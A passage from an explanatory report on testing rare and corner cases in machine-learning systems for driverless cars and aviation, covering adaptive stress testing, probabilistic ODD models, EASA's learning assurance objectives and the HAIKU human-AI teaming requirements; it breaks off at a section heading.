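In random simulation, most runs show only uneventful driving. If one run in a million ends in a collision, engineers need about a million runs to see one. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards a collision. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers later applied it to driverless cars.

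A search program controls the car's surroundings but not the car itself. At each time step, it selects small disturbances, such as how quickly a pedestrian speeds up or how much error the sensors add. The simulator advances the scene and calculates how close the car came to a collision and how probable those disturbances are in real traffic. After each run, the program gets a score, or reward, and adjusts its choices to score higher on the next run.

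A typical reward can be written as

score = sum of log *p* − penalty,

where *p* is the probability of the disturbances at each step. The penalty is zero if the run ends in a collision. Otherwise it is a large fixed amount plus a further amount for every metre by which the car missed. In this invented example, the fixed penalty is 100 and each metre adds 10.

| Run | Probability of all its disturbances | Closest distance | Score |
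|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian crosses normally | 0.73 | 2 m | −120.3 |
| She walks faster than usual | 0.027 | 0.5 m | −108.6 |
| She speeds up while the sensors slightly misjudge her position | 0.001 | Collision | −6.9 |
| She suddenly sprints into the road | 0.000025 | Collision | −10.6 |

The distance term guides the search from ordinary crossings to near misses and then to collisions. The logarithm steers it toward the more likely collisions. Without the logarithm, the program would learn to move pedestrians suddenly into the car's path, and engineers would collect accidents that no driver could have avoided.

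The method produces examples of failures but no failure rate, because the runs are deliberately unrepresentative. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, since the program may have become stuck among similar scenes. The program can only vary what the engineers have put in the simulator, so if the simulated pedestrians never push bicycles, it will never find a crash that depends on someone pushing one.

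Liao and colleagues describe related tools that evolve scenarios with genetic algorithms or remove duplicates from the results. In their survey, search-based testing was more common in research institutes than in companies.

### Injecting mistakes instead of causes

Another method tests perception failures without listing their causes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the information that a simulated car's perception software passed to its driving software. They made the car miss a vehicle, detect one that wasn't there, lose sight of a whole region, see everything shifted or rotated, or receive its information late. A dirty lens, a damaged camera and a badly trained network could all lead to the same missed vehicle, so one test can cover many causes.

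The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, a little over half of them with such errors. The errors raised the odds of a collision to 3.09 times the baseline and reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. Missing a vehicle was the most dangerous error, raising the odds to 5.2 times the baseline. Shifting the scene in a straight line had no clear effect on collisions but brought the vehicles closer together.

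The details depended heavily on this one intersection. Rotating the car's perception by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. A team that tested only rotations to the left might have concluded that a misaligned sensor is harmless. A delay of 20 simulation cycles made no clear difference, while 40 cycles tripled the odds. Errors about the third car in the cross traffic made collisions less likely than in the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this pattern to the layout and the timing of the traffic.

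This approach replaces the list of causes with a list of six kinds of error. None of them quite matches the Tempe vehicle's changing labels for the pedestrian.

### Generated scenes

Engineers can create rare scenes with software instead of waiting for them. Adding artificial fog to ordinary photographs takes little work, because the cars and pedestrians don't move and the existing labels still apply. Schmidt and colleagues tested two networks that divide street scenes into roads, vehicles, people and so on, in three densities of this fog. The stronger network's overlap with the correct regions fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 68.5% in the thickest, and the weaker one's fell from 58.8% to 51.9%.

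Language models can write whole scenarios, including combinations that engineers may not have considered. But 76% of the survey responses on this subject, apparently 16 out of 21, described the generated scenarios as inaccurate. Liao and colleagues give examples such as a car that goes from 0 to 100 mph instantly and a vehicle described as both stopped at an intersection and moving forward. Testers have to discard these scenarios, or they will spend time correcting failures that cannot happen.

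A more serious problem is that generated conditions, such as artificial fog, may look convincing to a person but differ from real ones in ways that affect a camera or a network. Good results on generated scenes are therefore strong evidence only if the team has checked a sample of those scenes against real recordings.

### Monitoring for surprises in service

Some situations will escape every test, so engineers also want the car to detect when its surroundings differ from its training data. Schmidt and colleagues built such a detector using the method described earlier, which measures how densely the training images cluster around a new one. They trained the network on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs without bad weather, and tested whether the detector could identify images from outside that collection.

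With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unusual images, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.33% of the ordinary ones on ACDC, a separate collection of images of driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness. On Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog, it wrongly flagged 64%.

Much of that average comes from light fog. The table gives the results by density, with visibility calculated from the fog settings.

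| Visibility | Chance that a foggy image scores as more unusual than a clear one | Clear images wrongly flagged when 95% of foggy ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 m | 68% | 84% |
| About 300 m | 87% | 45% |
| About 150 m | 98.5% | 7% |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that light fog is hard to detect because it is close to the training data, and that it does little harm to the network's performance. The results support both points, but the evidence that detection rises steadily with thicker fog comes from only three fog levels.

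The detector's near-perfect result on ACDC may depend less on weather than it appears to. The ACDC photographs came from a different collection, so the detector could have responded to the camera or the streets. It also flagged almost everything in A2D2, which the researchers had chosen as only a minor change of setting. The artificial fog, which leaves the camera and streets unchanged, was the harder test.

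At a false alarm rate of 0.33%, a car that checked one image a second would raise about 12 false alarms an hour, though many might come in clusters because successive images are similar. If each alarm led to a request for remote help, a fleet of a thousand cars would make about 12,000 unnecessary requests an hour. Engineers could avoid this by having the car only save a recording after an isolated alarm, and slow down only when alarms persist. Studying the recordings would still help engineers identify previously unknown hazards.

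### Neuron coverage

Coverage can also refer to the inside of a network. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons.

Testers of ordinary software measure how many lines of a program their tests have run, because a line that has never run may contain a fault. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks, where a neuron that has never been active may take part in behaviour nobody has seen. Later versions measure how strongly neurons respond, or how simple features combine into complex ones.

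High neuron coverage is easy to reach. If one test activates five of ten neurons and a second test activates the other five, coverage is 100%, but the tests have produced only two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible on/off patterns.

The figure also doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position in the picture might have reached full coverage on pictures with the usual arrangement, without any sign that it had learned the wrong rule. If a network has learned nothing about hand-held stop signs, it may have no idle neuron that would reveal the gap.

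Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that such tests can point to systematic errors but objects that they cannot prove the system fit for its intended use. End-to-end systems use one network to turn sensor data directly into driving actions. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, half of the participants who worked on these systems reported tests with partial access to the system's internal workings, but none reported tests with full access. Neuron coverage can help a developer look for parts of a network that the tests have not exercised, but it has little value as evidence in a safety case.

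### The operational design domain as a probability distribution

Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, makes a different criticism of pairwise testing. Because the method uses rare and common values about equally often, the share of tests a system passes has no clear relation to how often the system will fail in service.

His example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained it by weighting their cat and dog results in that ratio.

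Wiesbrock proposes to describe the whole operational design domain this way. Engineers first list the things that can appear in it and divide their properties into classes, such as slow and fast. They give each property its overall frequency and describe how properties depend on each other, for instance that high-speed railway lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. Test cases come from random draws with these probabilities, and the software fills in exact values, such as 87 km/h for a "fast" train.

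Because the tests are a random sample from a stated distribution, ordinary statistics can determine how many are needed. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the engineers expect. Wiesbrock's formula is

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and approving a bad one. If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 and an expected rate of half that, the formula requires about 31,500 tests. For a limit of one in a million, it requires about 31.5 million.

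The larger number of tests gives a good system a fair chance to pass. Under the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would also support a limit of one failure in 1,000, but a system with half that failure rate would get through all 3,000 only about 22% of the time.

A tester who has met the requirement can claim, at the chosen level of confidence, that the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations drawn from the described distribution. This claim is much more useful than "we covered every pair". The same model lets a tester make separate claims about subgroups. Wiesbrock imagines a system that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin and still meets its overall limit. He would require the system to meet the limit for each group.

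Sampling by frequency is a poor way to find corner cases. A combination that occurs once in 100 million situations will almost certainly be absent from 31,500 tests. Engineers can test rare classes more often than they occur and then weight the results to match real frequencies, as Wiesbrock suggests for existing test sets, but this works only if every class has some tests. His criticism of pairwise testing is therefore right about estimating failure rates but matters less for discovering failures, and a team needs tests for both purposes.

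The claim also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to different situations. A car that fails at hand-held stop signs could stay within its limit under the model and still fail often in a district with many roadworks. A benchmark of road scenes has the same problem.

Wiesbrock also assumes that each class is narrow enough for the failure rate to be roughly the same throughout, and admits that this is hardly possible to ensure in practice. He demonstrates the method on a simplified railway where trains and cars move independently of each other, and says the next step is a detailed trial on a real AI system. The method is still only a proposal for city streets, which have far more kinds of road user.

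### When the list of conditions is incomplete

Each of these coverage figures is a share of a total that depends on which conditions somebody chose to list. Suppose the ten conditions in the pairwise example leave out the state of the traffic lights, which can be working, flashing, dark or replaced by a police officer, and all 30 tests take place with working lights. The team reports covering 720 of 720 pairs, but adding the eleventh condition raises the total to 880, of which the tests have covered 760, or 86%. The 120 untested pairs all involve flashing lights, dark lights or an officer. The team could not detect the omission from the results, because the tests pass just as they would with a complete list.

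A probability model has the same weakness, since a situation missing from the model has a probability of zero and never enters the sample. If f is the failure rate inside the model and u is the share of real driving that falls outside it, then the true failure rate could be as high as

(1 − u) × f + u.

If f is one in 1,000 and u is 1%, the true rate could be about 1.1%, eleven times the tested rate. More tests from the same model would lower f but not u.

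In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for estimating how much is missing from a list like this, and credited it to Alan Turing. Applied to driving, people record every kind of hazard they meet on the road, count the kinds they have met exactly once, and divide that count by the miles driven. The result estimates how often, per mile, they will meet a kind they have never seen. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, many others that are about as rare have probably not turned up yet.

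The two hypothetical worlds in the first section show how well this can work. In the world with 10,000 equally frequent kinds of hazard, engineers would have met only about five kinds exactly once after 100 million miles, so a new kind would appear about every 22 million miles. In the world with 100 frequent kinds and a million rare ones, they would have met about 47,600 kinds exactly once over the same distance, and a new kind would appear about every 2,100 miles. Engineers could therefore tell which world they were in by counting the kinds they had met exactly once.

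A coverage figure therefore measures the share of its listed conditions that a team has tested. The only evidence that the list itself is nearly complete is a falling rate of new kinds of event on the road. This evidence applies only to the places and seasons in which the cars have driven, and it cannot be used to predict how serious the next new event will be.

A log also depends on people noticing the events. In Austin, nobody counted the taxis that passed stopped school buses until the school district checked its camera footage, so a log kept before then would not have shown the problem.

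## The European aviation regulator's requirements for corner cases

In European aviation, a company has to state and justify the conditions in which a machine learning system will operate before using it for safety-related work in an aircraft or a control tower. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants the company to show that its data cover those conditions and to test the trained model on the rare ones.

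EASA set out these requirements in a March 2024 concept paper, which it calls a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. The paper isn't law, but EASA can refer to it in individual approval projects until formal rules exist.

### Learning assurance

For ordinary aviation software, engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into more detailed ones, and check the code against them. This works badly for a trained network because it may have millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement that someone could check.

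EASA therefore adds learning assurance, the planned steps a company takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The company must also show that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

Engineers usually draw the traditional development process as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's version is a W because the learning steps form a second V inside the first. *MLEAP*, the final report of a research project for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes how a team manages its data, trains the model and verifies it. The team then produces the inference model, the version that will run in service, and verifies that too, because engineers may compress a model to fit the aircraft's computer, which can change its answers.

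Airborne equipment has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At first, EASA will accept machine-learning models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) only at levels below B, and models trained without labels (unsupervised learning) only at level D. The model must also be frozen at approval, so it cannot continue learning in flight.

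These limits are sensible because rare failures are hard to measure. For large aeroplanes, regulators want catastrophic system failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure.

### From the operation to a list of parameters

One of the concept paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system, which EASA studied with the company Daedalean. In a simpler, hypothetical system of this kind, a camera detects the runway and a display shows the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up with it.

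Under EASA's objective CO-01, the company lists the people who will use the system, with their roles and expected training. CO-02 covers their goals and main tasks, and CO-03 requires the company to define which equipment belongs to the system. For CO-04, the company writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system and must include scenarios in which the AI does not perform as expected.

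The concept of operations also defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system is meant to operate. For the runway camera, these might be daytime landings on paved runways. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in more detail for the part that contains the model. Objective DA-03 requires the company to define the ODD's parameters, which might look like this:

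| Parameter | Range in the ODD | Rare part of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sun | Any daytime position | Almost directly behind the runway |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | 5 to 6 km |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or partly covered in snow | Partly covered in snow |
| Runway width | 18 to 60 m | Under 23 m |
| Crosswind | Up to 20 knots | Over 15 knots |

Crosswind belongs in the list because the pilot points the nose into the wind, so the camera views the runway at an angle. EASA also wants the company to account for parameters that depend on others, for example by allowing snow only at low temperatures.

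EASA defines an edge case by one rare parameter value and a corner case by at least two. For example, a landing towards a low sun is an edge case, but it becomes a corner case if the runway is also partly covered in snow. The company therefore needs to know each parameter's limits and how often its values occur.

The definition has a less obvious consequence. Suppose there are k parameters, each with a rare value on a share r of landings, independently of one another. The share of landings that count as corner cases is

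1 − (1 − r)^k − k × r × (1 − r)^(k−1).

If each rare value occurs on one landing in 20, 2.3% of landings are corner cases under the five parameters above. With 20 parameters, the share rises to 26%. A company that describes the same landings in more detail therefore has many more corner cases to test. A company that reports few corner cases may just have a short list of parameters.

### Data requirements and the number of landings

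Objective DA-04 requires the company to write down the quality its data must have. The company must then verify the data against those requirements (DM-07) and confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate (DM-08).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks, among other properties, whether data are complete, meaning they cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, meaning conditions appear about as often as they do in service. These two properties can conflict because a representative dataset contains few corner cases. In a slide presentation on the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, EASA (2024) calls balancing representativeness and diversity a "delicate task".

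For the runway camera, 10,000 typical landings would include about 226 corner cases, but only about 25 would combine a low sun with snow, if the two are independent. Even if the model made no mistakes on those 25, its failure rate for that combination could be as high as 12%.

To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need about 300 landings for each pair of rare values. The five parameters form ten such pairs, so 3,000 deliberately chosen landings would be enough, compared with about 120,000 typical ones. A data requirement under DA-04 could state this number. The chosen landings would make the collection less representative, so the company would have to weight the results before estimating how often the system fails in service.

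The number of images can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 600 during a one-minute approach, so 25 landings produce 15,000 images. Successive images are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 25 independent examples than to 15,000. If the company puts some images from a landing in the training set and others in the test set, the model will also score well because it is tested on scenes almost the same as those it was trained on. Galibert and colleagues list inappropriate data splits among the common mistakes in developing such systems.

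### Training and the promise about new data

Before training, the company sets requirements for stability and robustness, with acceptable limits (LM-02). It must also justify its choice of model (LM-07), because a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible can memorise chance patterns in the training data. The company has to show that it can reproduce the training process, and it analyses whether the learning algorithm is stable (LM-11). If two training runs produce models that behave very differently in snow, a good test result may be partly due to luck.

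LM-04 is one of the hardest objectives, because it requires quantifiable guarantees of how well the model will do on new data. The company can use them to support its safety case. A basic guarantee from learning theory is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where M is the number of different models that training could have produced, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong.

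This formula gives no useful guarantee for a large network. A network with a million parameters, each stored in eight bits, can take 2^8,000,000 forms, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With a million training examples and δ = 5%, the formula limits the true error to 166 percentage points above the training error, but no error can exceed 100% anyway. More advanced guarantees use other properties of the network, such as the size of its parameters. Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures of this kind can give better values to models that generalise worse.

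LM-14 therefore requires the company to verify the guarantee with test data. The test set was not used in training, so the term ln M disappears. With 10,000 independent test landings, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, at 95% confidence. For the 226 corner cases among them, the margin is 8.1 points. Both margins assume that the test landings resemble those in service.

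### Verification on rare cases

The company must measure the model's performance on the test data (LM-09) and check its behaviour against each requirement (LM-10). It must also verify that the model is stable (LM-12) and robust in adverse conditions (LM-13). Galibert and colleagues note that EASA's idea of robustness includes edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs, so tests of low sun and snow fit under LM-13.

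EASA lists empirical, statistical and formal methods for this work. Empirical and statistical methods test individual examples, while a formal method can prove something about every input in a range. For example, an artificial neuron might calculate 2a − b, or output zero if the result is negative. If a lies between 1 and 1.1, and b between 0.5 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.4 and 1.7. A program can apply the same reasoning layer by layer to prove that a small change in any pixel cannot make the camera system stop detecting the runway.

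Such a proof covers only changes that engineers can express as ranges of numbers. They can easily express a slightly darker picture this way, but not snow that hides half the runway markings. Formal methods are therefore better suited to proving stability than to covering many of the corner cases a pilot would worry about.

The table gathers the steps for the runway camera. The last column describes the records in ordinary words, which are not EASA's titles.

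| Question | Objectives | Record that would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system, and for what? | CO-01 to CO-04 | System definition and concept of operations, with normal and degraded scenarios |
| Which conditions matter? | DA-03 | List of ODD parameters, ranges and dependencies |
| Which data are good enough? | DA-04 | Data requirements, such as 300 landings for each rare pair |
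| Do the data and the ODD fit the task? | DM-07, DM-08 | Data verification report |
| Is the training sound? | LM-07, LM-11 | Reasons for choosing the model, and results of repeated training runs |
| Will it work on new data? | LM-04, LM-14 | Calculated guarantee and its check on test data |
| Does it meet its requirements? | LM-09, LM-10 | Test results and a list linking each requirement to its tests |
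| Does it cope with disturbances and rare conditions? | LM-02, LM-12, LM-13 | Agreed limits, with stability and robustness results |

After approval, EASA wants the system to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations, and the data in service can be checked against the ODD. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a company will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. For the runway camera, a useful record would include every landing on which the pilot rejected the guidance, even if all the parameters were within their limits.

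### What MLEAP tried

EASA's objectives set out what a company must show but mostly leave the method open. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical methods from May 2022 to May 2024, with €1.475 million from the EU. The French testing laboratory LNE worked on data, Airbus Protect on generalisation and the software company Numalis on robustness. Their conclusions are not official EASA positions.

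The researchers first tried methods on simple public datasets, such as pictures of handwritten digits. They then moved on to larger datasets they knew well, and finally to three aviation tasks.

| Task | Conditions the data must cover | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Turning air traffic controllers' speech into text | Noise, accents, speed of speech and names of checkpoints | At most 10% of words wrong |
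| Finding lightning damage and dents on aircraft | Indoor and outdoor pictures, with acceptable light and blur | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu, which tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft | The ranges in an existing set of lookup tables | Behaviour similar to the reference system |

Completeness is unusually easy to check for ACAS Xu because its data come from tables with known ranges, so engineers can calculate which entries are missing. They can't do this for controllers' speech, because no table lists every accent, phrase and engine noise that a recording might contain.

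Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, and drew on over 80 publications. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a subset of those factors. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed careful expert analysis. Methods for tables and images gave some useful information, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech did not. They concluded that no single method or tool was sufficient.

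They still considered the results encouraging, and dismissed few of the methods. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses in the data. This is good advice, because the second step can expose a problem that the people who wrote the ODD did not foresee. The recommendation also means that a company can't judge its data set just once.

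Average targets can hide serious errors. If one word in ten is wrong and errors are independent, only about 35% of ten-word instructions are entirely correct. A mistake in an aircraft's call sign or altitude also matters far more than one in "good morning". Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure when damage is rare, so the damage detector's target makes sense only as the share of damage found, which is how Galibert and colleagues seem to intend it. A company would also need a limit on false alarms.

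### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts applications into levels by how people and the system share decisions and actions. The 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA now also describes a Level 0 for systems that process information but have neither direct contact with the user nor a link to decisions.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1A | The system augments a person's abilities, and the person decides and acts |
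| 1B | The system helps the person choose a decision or action, and the person carries it out |
| 2A | The system can decide and act within a fixed division of tasks, under the person's oversight |
| 2B | The person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision |

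The runway camera is Level 1 because the pilot flies the aircraft. It would be Level 2 if it also steered the aircraft towards the runway and the pilot could override it. By analogy, the mammography tools are Level 1, and Uber's test car in Tempe was close to Level 2A. Waymo's taxis are closer to Level 3A, although their remote workers mainly respond to requests.

The boundary between Levels 2A and 2B depends on who can change the division of tasks. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. This division follows a plan set in advance at Level 2A, but at Level 2B the pilot and the system can change it during the descent, so both need current information about the situation and a good way to communicate. EASA adds that the system has only a representation of the situation, not awareness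 in the human sense.

### What a human-AI team adds

A flexible division of tasks between the pilot and the system can adapt to unusual situations that a fixed one may not suit, but it is harder to test and adds a new kind of failure, in which each leaves a task to the other. EASA's rule that they must not both hold the same task at the same time prevents direct conflict over the controls, but it doesn't by itself ensure that one of them is doing each task.

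EASA's human factors guidance therefore has separate parts on error management and failure management. A pilot may misunderstand a display that is working correctly, or accept a wrong answer. Better training might prevent these errors, but if the camera fails, the pilot still has to land without it.

At Level 2, the user must keep full oversight and be able to override the system at any time. This only helps if the user has time to recognise the problem. An airliner on a normal approach at 140 knots descends about 3.8 metres a second, so from 200 feet it reaches the runway in about 16 seconds. A company that relies on the pilot should test how long pilots take to notice a wrong alignment in low sun and snow, and how well they recover from it.

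EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The questions it suggests include whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations and how the company has dealt with alerts, overrides and training. HAIKU, a European research project, has compiled a more detailed list.

EASA also proposes that a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The radiologists in the Nottingham experiment did not check the software's output independently. When they could see its marks, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed. An aviation company that claims this exemption should have to show that people still catch the tool's mistakes after seeing its answer.

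### When a parameter is missing from the ODD

Suppose the runway camera sometimes mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, and the company did not list nearby taxiways in its ODD. The system could still meet most of the objectives. The list under DA-03 would look complete, and the data would cover every combination on it. Tests in low sun, snow and crosswind would succeed at airports without a parallel taxiway. In service, the monitoring software would report every listed parameter as within its limits even while the aircraft was lining up with the taxiway.

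EASA calls such data "novelty", but the term doesn't help anyone find the missing parameter. DM-08 gives the best chance of catching the omission before approval because it requires the company to question the ODD as well as the data. Success then depends on whether one of the reviewers, such as a pilot, knows that taxiways can look like runways.

How the company collects its data also matters. Suppose 2% of 100,000 landings are beside a wide taxiway, and the camera system mistakes the taxiway for the runway in 5% of these. Those 100 errors are only 0.1% of all landings, so the average would still look excellent. But an engineer who examined the errors would quickly see that they all happened beside a wide taxiway. In this way, the trained model can help improve the ODD, as Galibert and colleagues recommend.

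If the company had collected landings only to fill the combinations in its table, it might have used a few convenient airports with no such taxiway, and the errors would not have appeared in the test results. A team should therefore collect part of its data without using the ODD as a filter, and investigate every surprising failure in it.

Accent is a parameter that a team could easily overlook in MLEAP's speech task, which required the system to work with French and Chinese accents. Four data sets from outside Airbus contained about 34 hours of speech, with accents including Czech, German, French and Australian, but no Chinese accent was listed. Airbus's own 150 hours included both required accents. If accent had not been a parameter, a team using only the outside recordings might have considered them complete.

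EASA's scheme might have helped in Tempe. Uber's ODD did not cover how pedestrians behave, but a concept of operations with realistic scenarios could have included a person crossing away from a marked crossing, which the company already knew was a hazard. The scheme would have helped less with a hazard nobody at the company knew about.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA is turning the concept paper into regulation under project RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link the work to the EU's AI Act. On 10 November 2025, the agency published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for individual areas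 of aviation.

The first proposal had not become binding law by September 2026, when EASA still described it as a proposal and listed no second one among its recent publications. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

On 3 June 2026, the agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge). At Level 3, the user may be remote or not involved at all, so the company cannot rely on a pilot in the cockpit to handle a corner case.

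The AI Act affects aviation mostly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover subjects such as data, human oversight and robustness. They require data sets to be sufficiently representative and call for people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to these requirements, for the areas of aviation that Article 108 identifies. A company that follows the resulting aviation rules should therefore not need a completely separate approval process for its corner cases.

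### The American approach and a shared standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a more gradual approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. It planned to work within existing approval processes, begin with lower-risk uses and learn from individual projects. If an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The FAA also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA refers to human-AI teams.

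Case-by-case approval lets specialists concentrate on the hazards of one product. For the runway camera, they might ask about taxiways even if no general rule mentioned them. But the next company might not learn about the problem if the discussion stayed confidential. EASA's numbered objectives make applications easier to compare, although they can lead a company to treat approval as form-filling.

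The two approaches are closer in practice than they seem, because EASA also applies its guidance through documents agreed for individual projects until its rules are final. A joint working group of the European standards body EUROCAE and the American-based SAE International has been developing a standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA said in 2024 that it would use the group's progress to complete its own advice on how to meet the objectives. A shared standard would let a company use much of the same evidence for both regulators, but the company would still have to choose the right parameters for its own system.

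### Objections and unsolved problems

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the lack of regulatory guidance on tools and methods. It also finds too little advice on how to turn assumptions about the whole operation into requirements for learning assurance. For the runway camera, this means turning "daytime landings" into a list that includes the position of the sun, and taxiways can be overlooked at this step.

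The criticism is fair, but a regulator would have trouble prescribing a method when MLEAP found none that worked alone. A compulsory tool could also give companies a false sense of completeness. EASA could still publish more filled-in examples, including ODDs in which reviewers found a missing parameter and explained how they found it. These would help applicants without requiring them all to use the same software.

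Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists transparency and human oversight among the challenges that the 2025 proposal addresses. EASA's concept paper requires explanations suited to the user, but it also allows for models that a company cannot fully explain, and calls for measures to reduce the remaining risk. For a pilot who has a few seconds to decide, a clear warning that the camera cannot find the runway reliably would be more useful than an explanation of the network's calculations.

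EASA acknowledges that current technology may not yet meet some of its objectives. It has noticed that the high safety standards are leading some applicants back to systems based on explicit knowledge and rules. Engineers can inspect such rules more easily than a network's parameters, which helps with approval, but they can still leave out a necessary rule, as Uber did for pedestrians away from crossings.

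## The HAIKU requirements for human-AI teams in cockpits and control towers

EASA's human factors guidance covers what a regulator wants to check before approving an AI system. HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, wrote a longer list for the people who design such systems for pilots and air traffic controllers. One of its 165 questions is whether the AI can cope with edge and corner cases. Several others concern whether the person notices when it can't, has time to act and can manage without the AI.

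### Three assistants

HAIKU ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in TRIMIS, a European Commission database of transport research. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months, lists 15 partners and six uses of AI. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) concentrates on the three uses with the closest teamwork. Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe.

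The first assistant, FOCUS, helps a pilot who is flying alone and is startled by a sudden event, such as a lightning strike. The shock can impair the pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects the shock from the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and follows the pilot's gaze with an eye tracker. If the pilot should be looking at a different instrument, FOCUS highlights it.

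COMBI helps a crew of two find another airport when bad weather closes their destination. It accounts for fuel, runways, weather and the passengers' onward journeys, and proposes up to three airports in less than a minute. Without it, the search can take 12 to 15 minutes.

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is for controllers at a single-runway airport. Their screens show each aircraft as an electronic strip, a small panel with the flight's details, and ISA numbers the strips in the order in which the aircraft should use the runway. If an arriving aircraft speeds up and no longer leaves enough time for a departure ahead of it, ISA puts the arrival first and marks the change with arrows. The new order takes effect after a short time unless the controller rejects it.

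### The 165 questions

Kirwan drew the questions from seven decades of research on how people work with machines and from existing aviation rules. One influence was Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". She pointed out that operators of highly automated equipment need more training, not less, because they must be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

| Area | Questions | Subjects |
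|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Involving pilots and controllers in the design |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who is in charge, and how tasks change hands |
| Sense-making | 44 | Shared awareness, explanations and emergencies |
| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | Keeping the whole crew informed |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Detecting the AI's mistakes and recovering from them |
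| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and how to teach them |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

These numbers add up to 167, so Kirwan's total or one of his counts is slightly off. He says 51 of the questions overlap with EASA's guidance. Most of the others cover subjects outside the regulator's current focus, such as staffing.

A review team usually spends a full day going through the HAIKU requirements for one assistant. According to Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the review team consists of the design owner, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the assistant. The team answers each question with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and justifies its answer. Not every question suits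 every design stage, so a team with an early sketch can leave staffing for later, but it should already know who will be in charge.

### The question about corner cases

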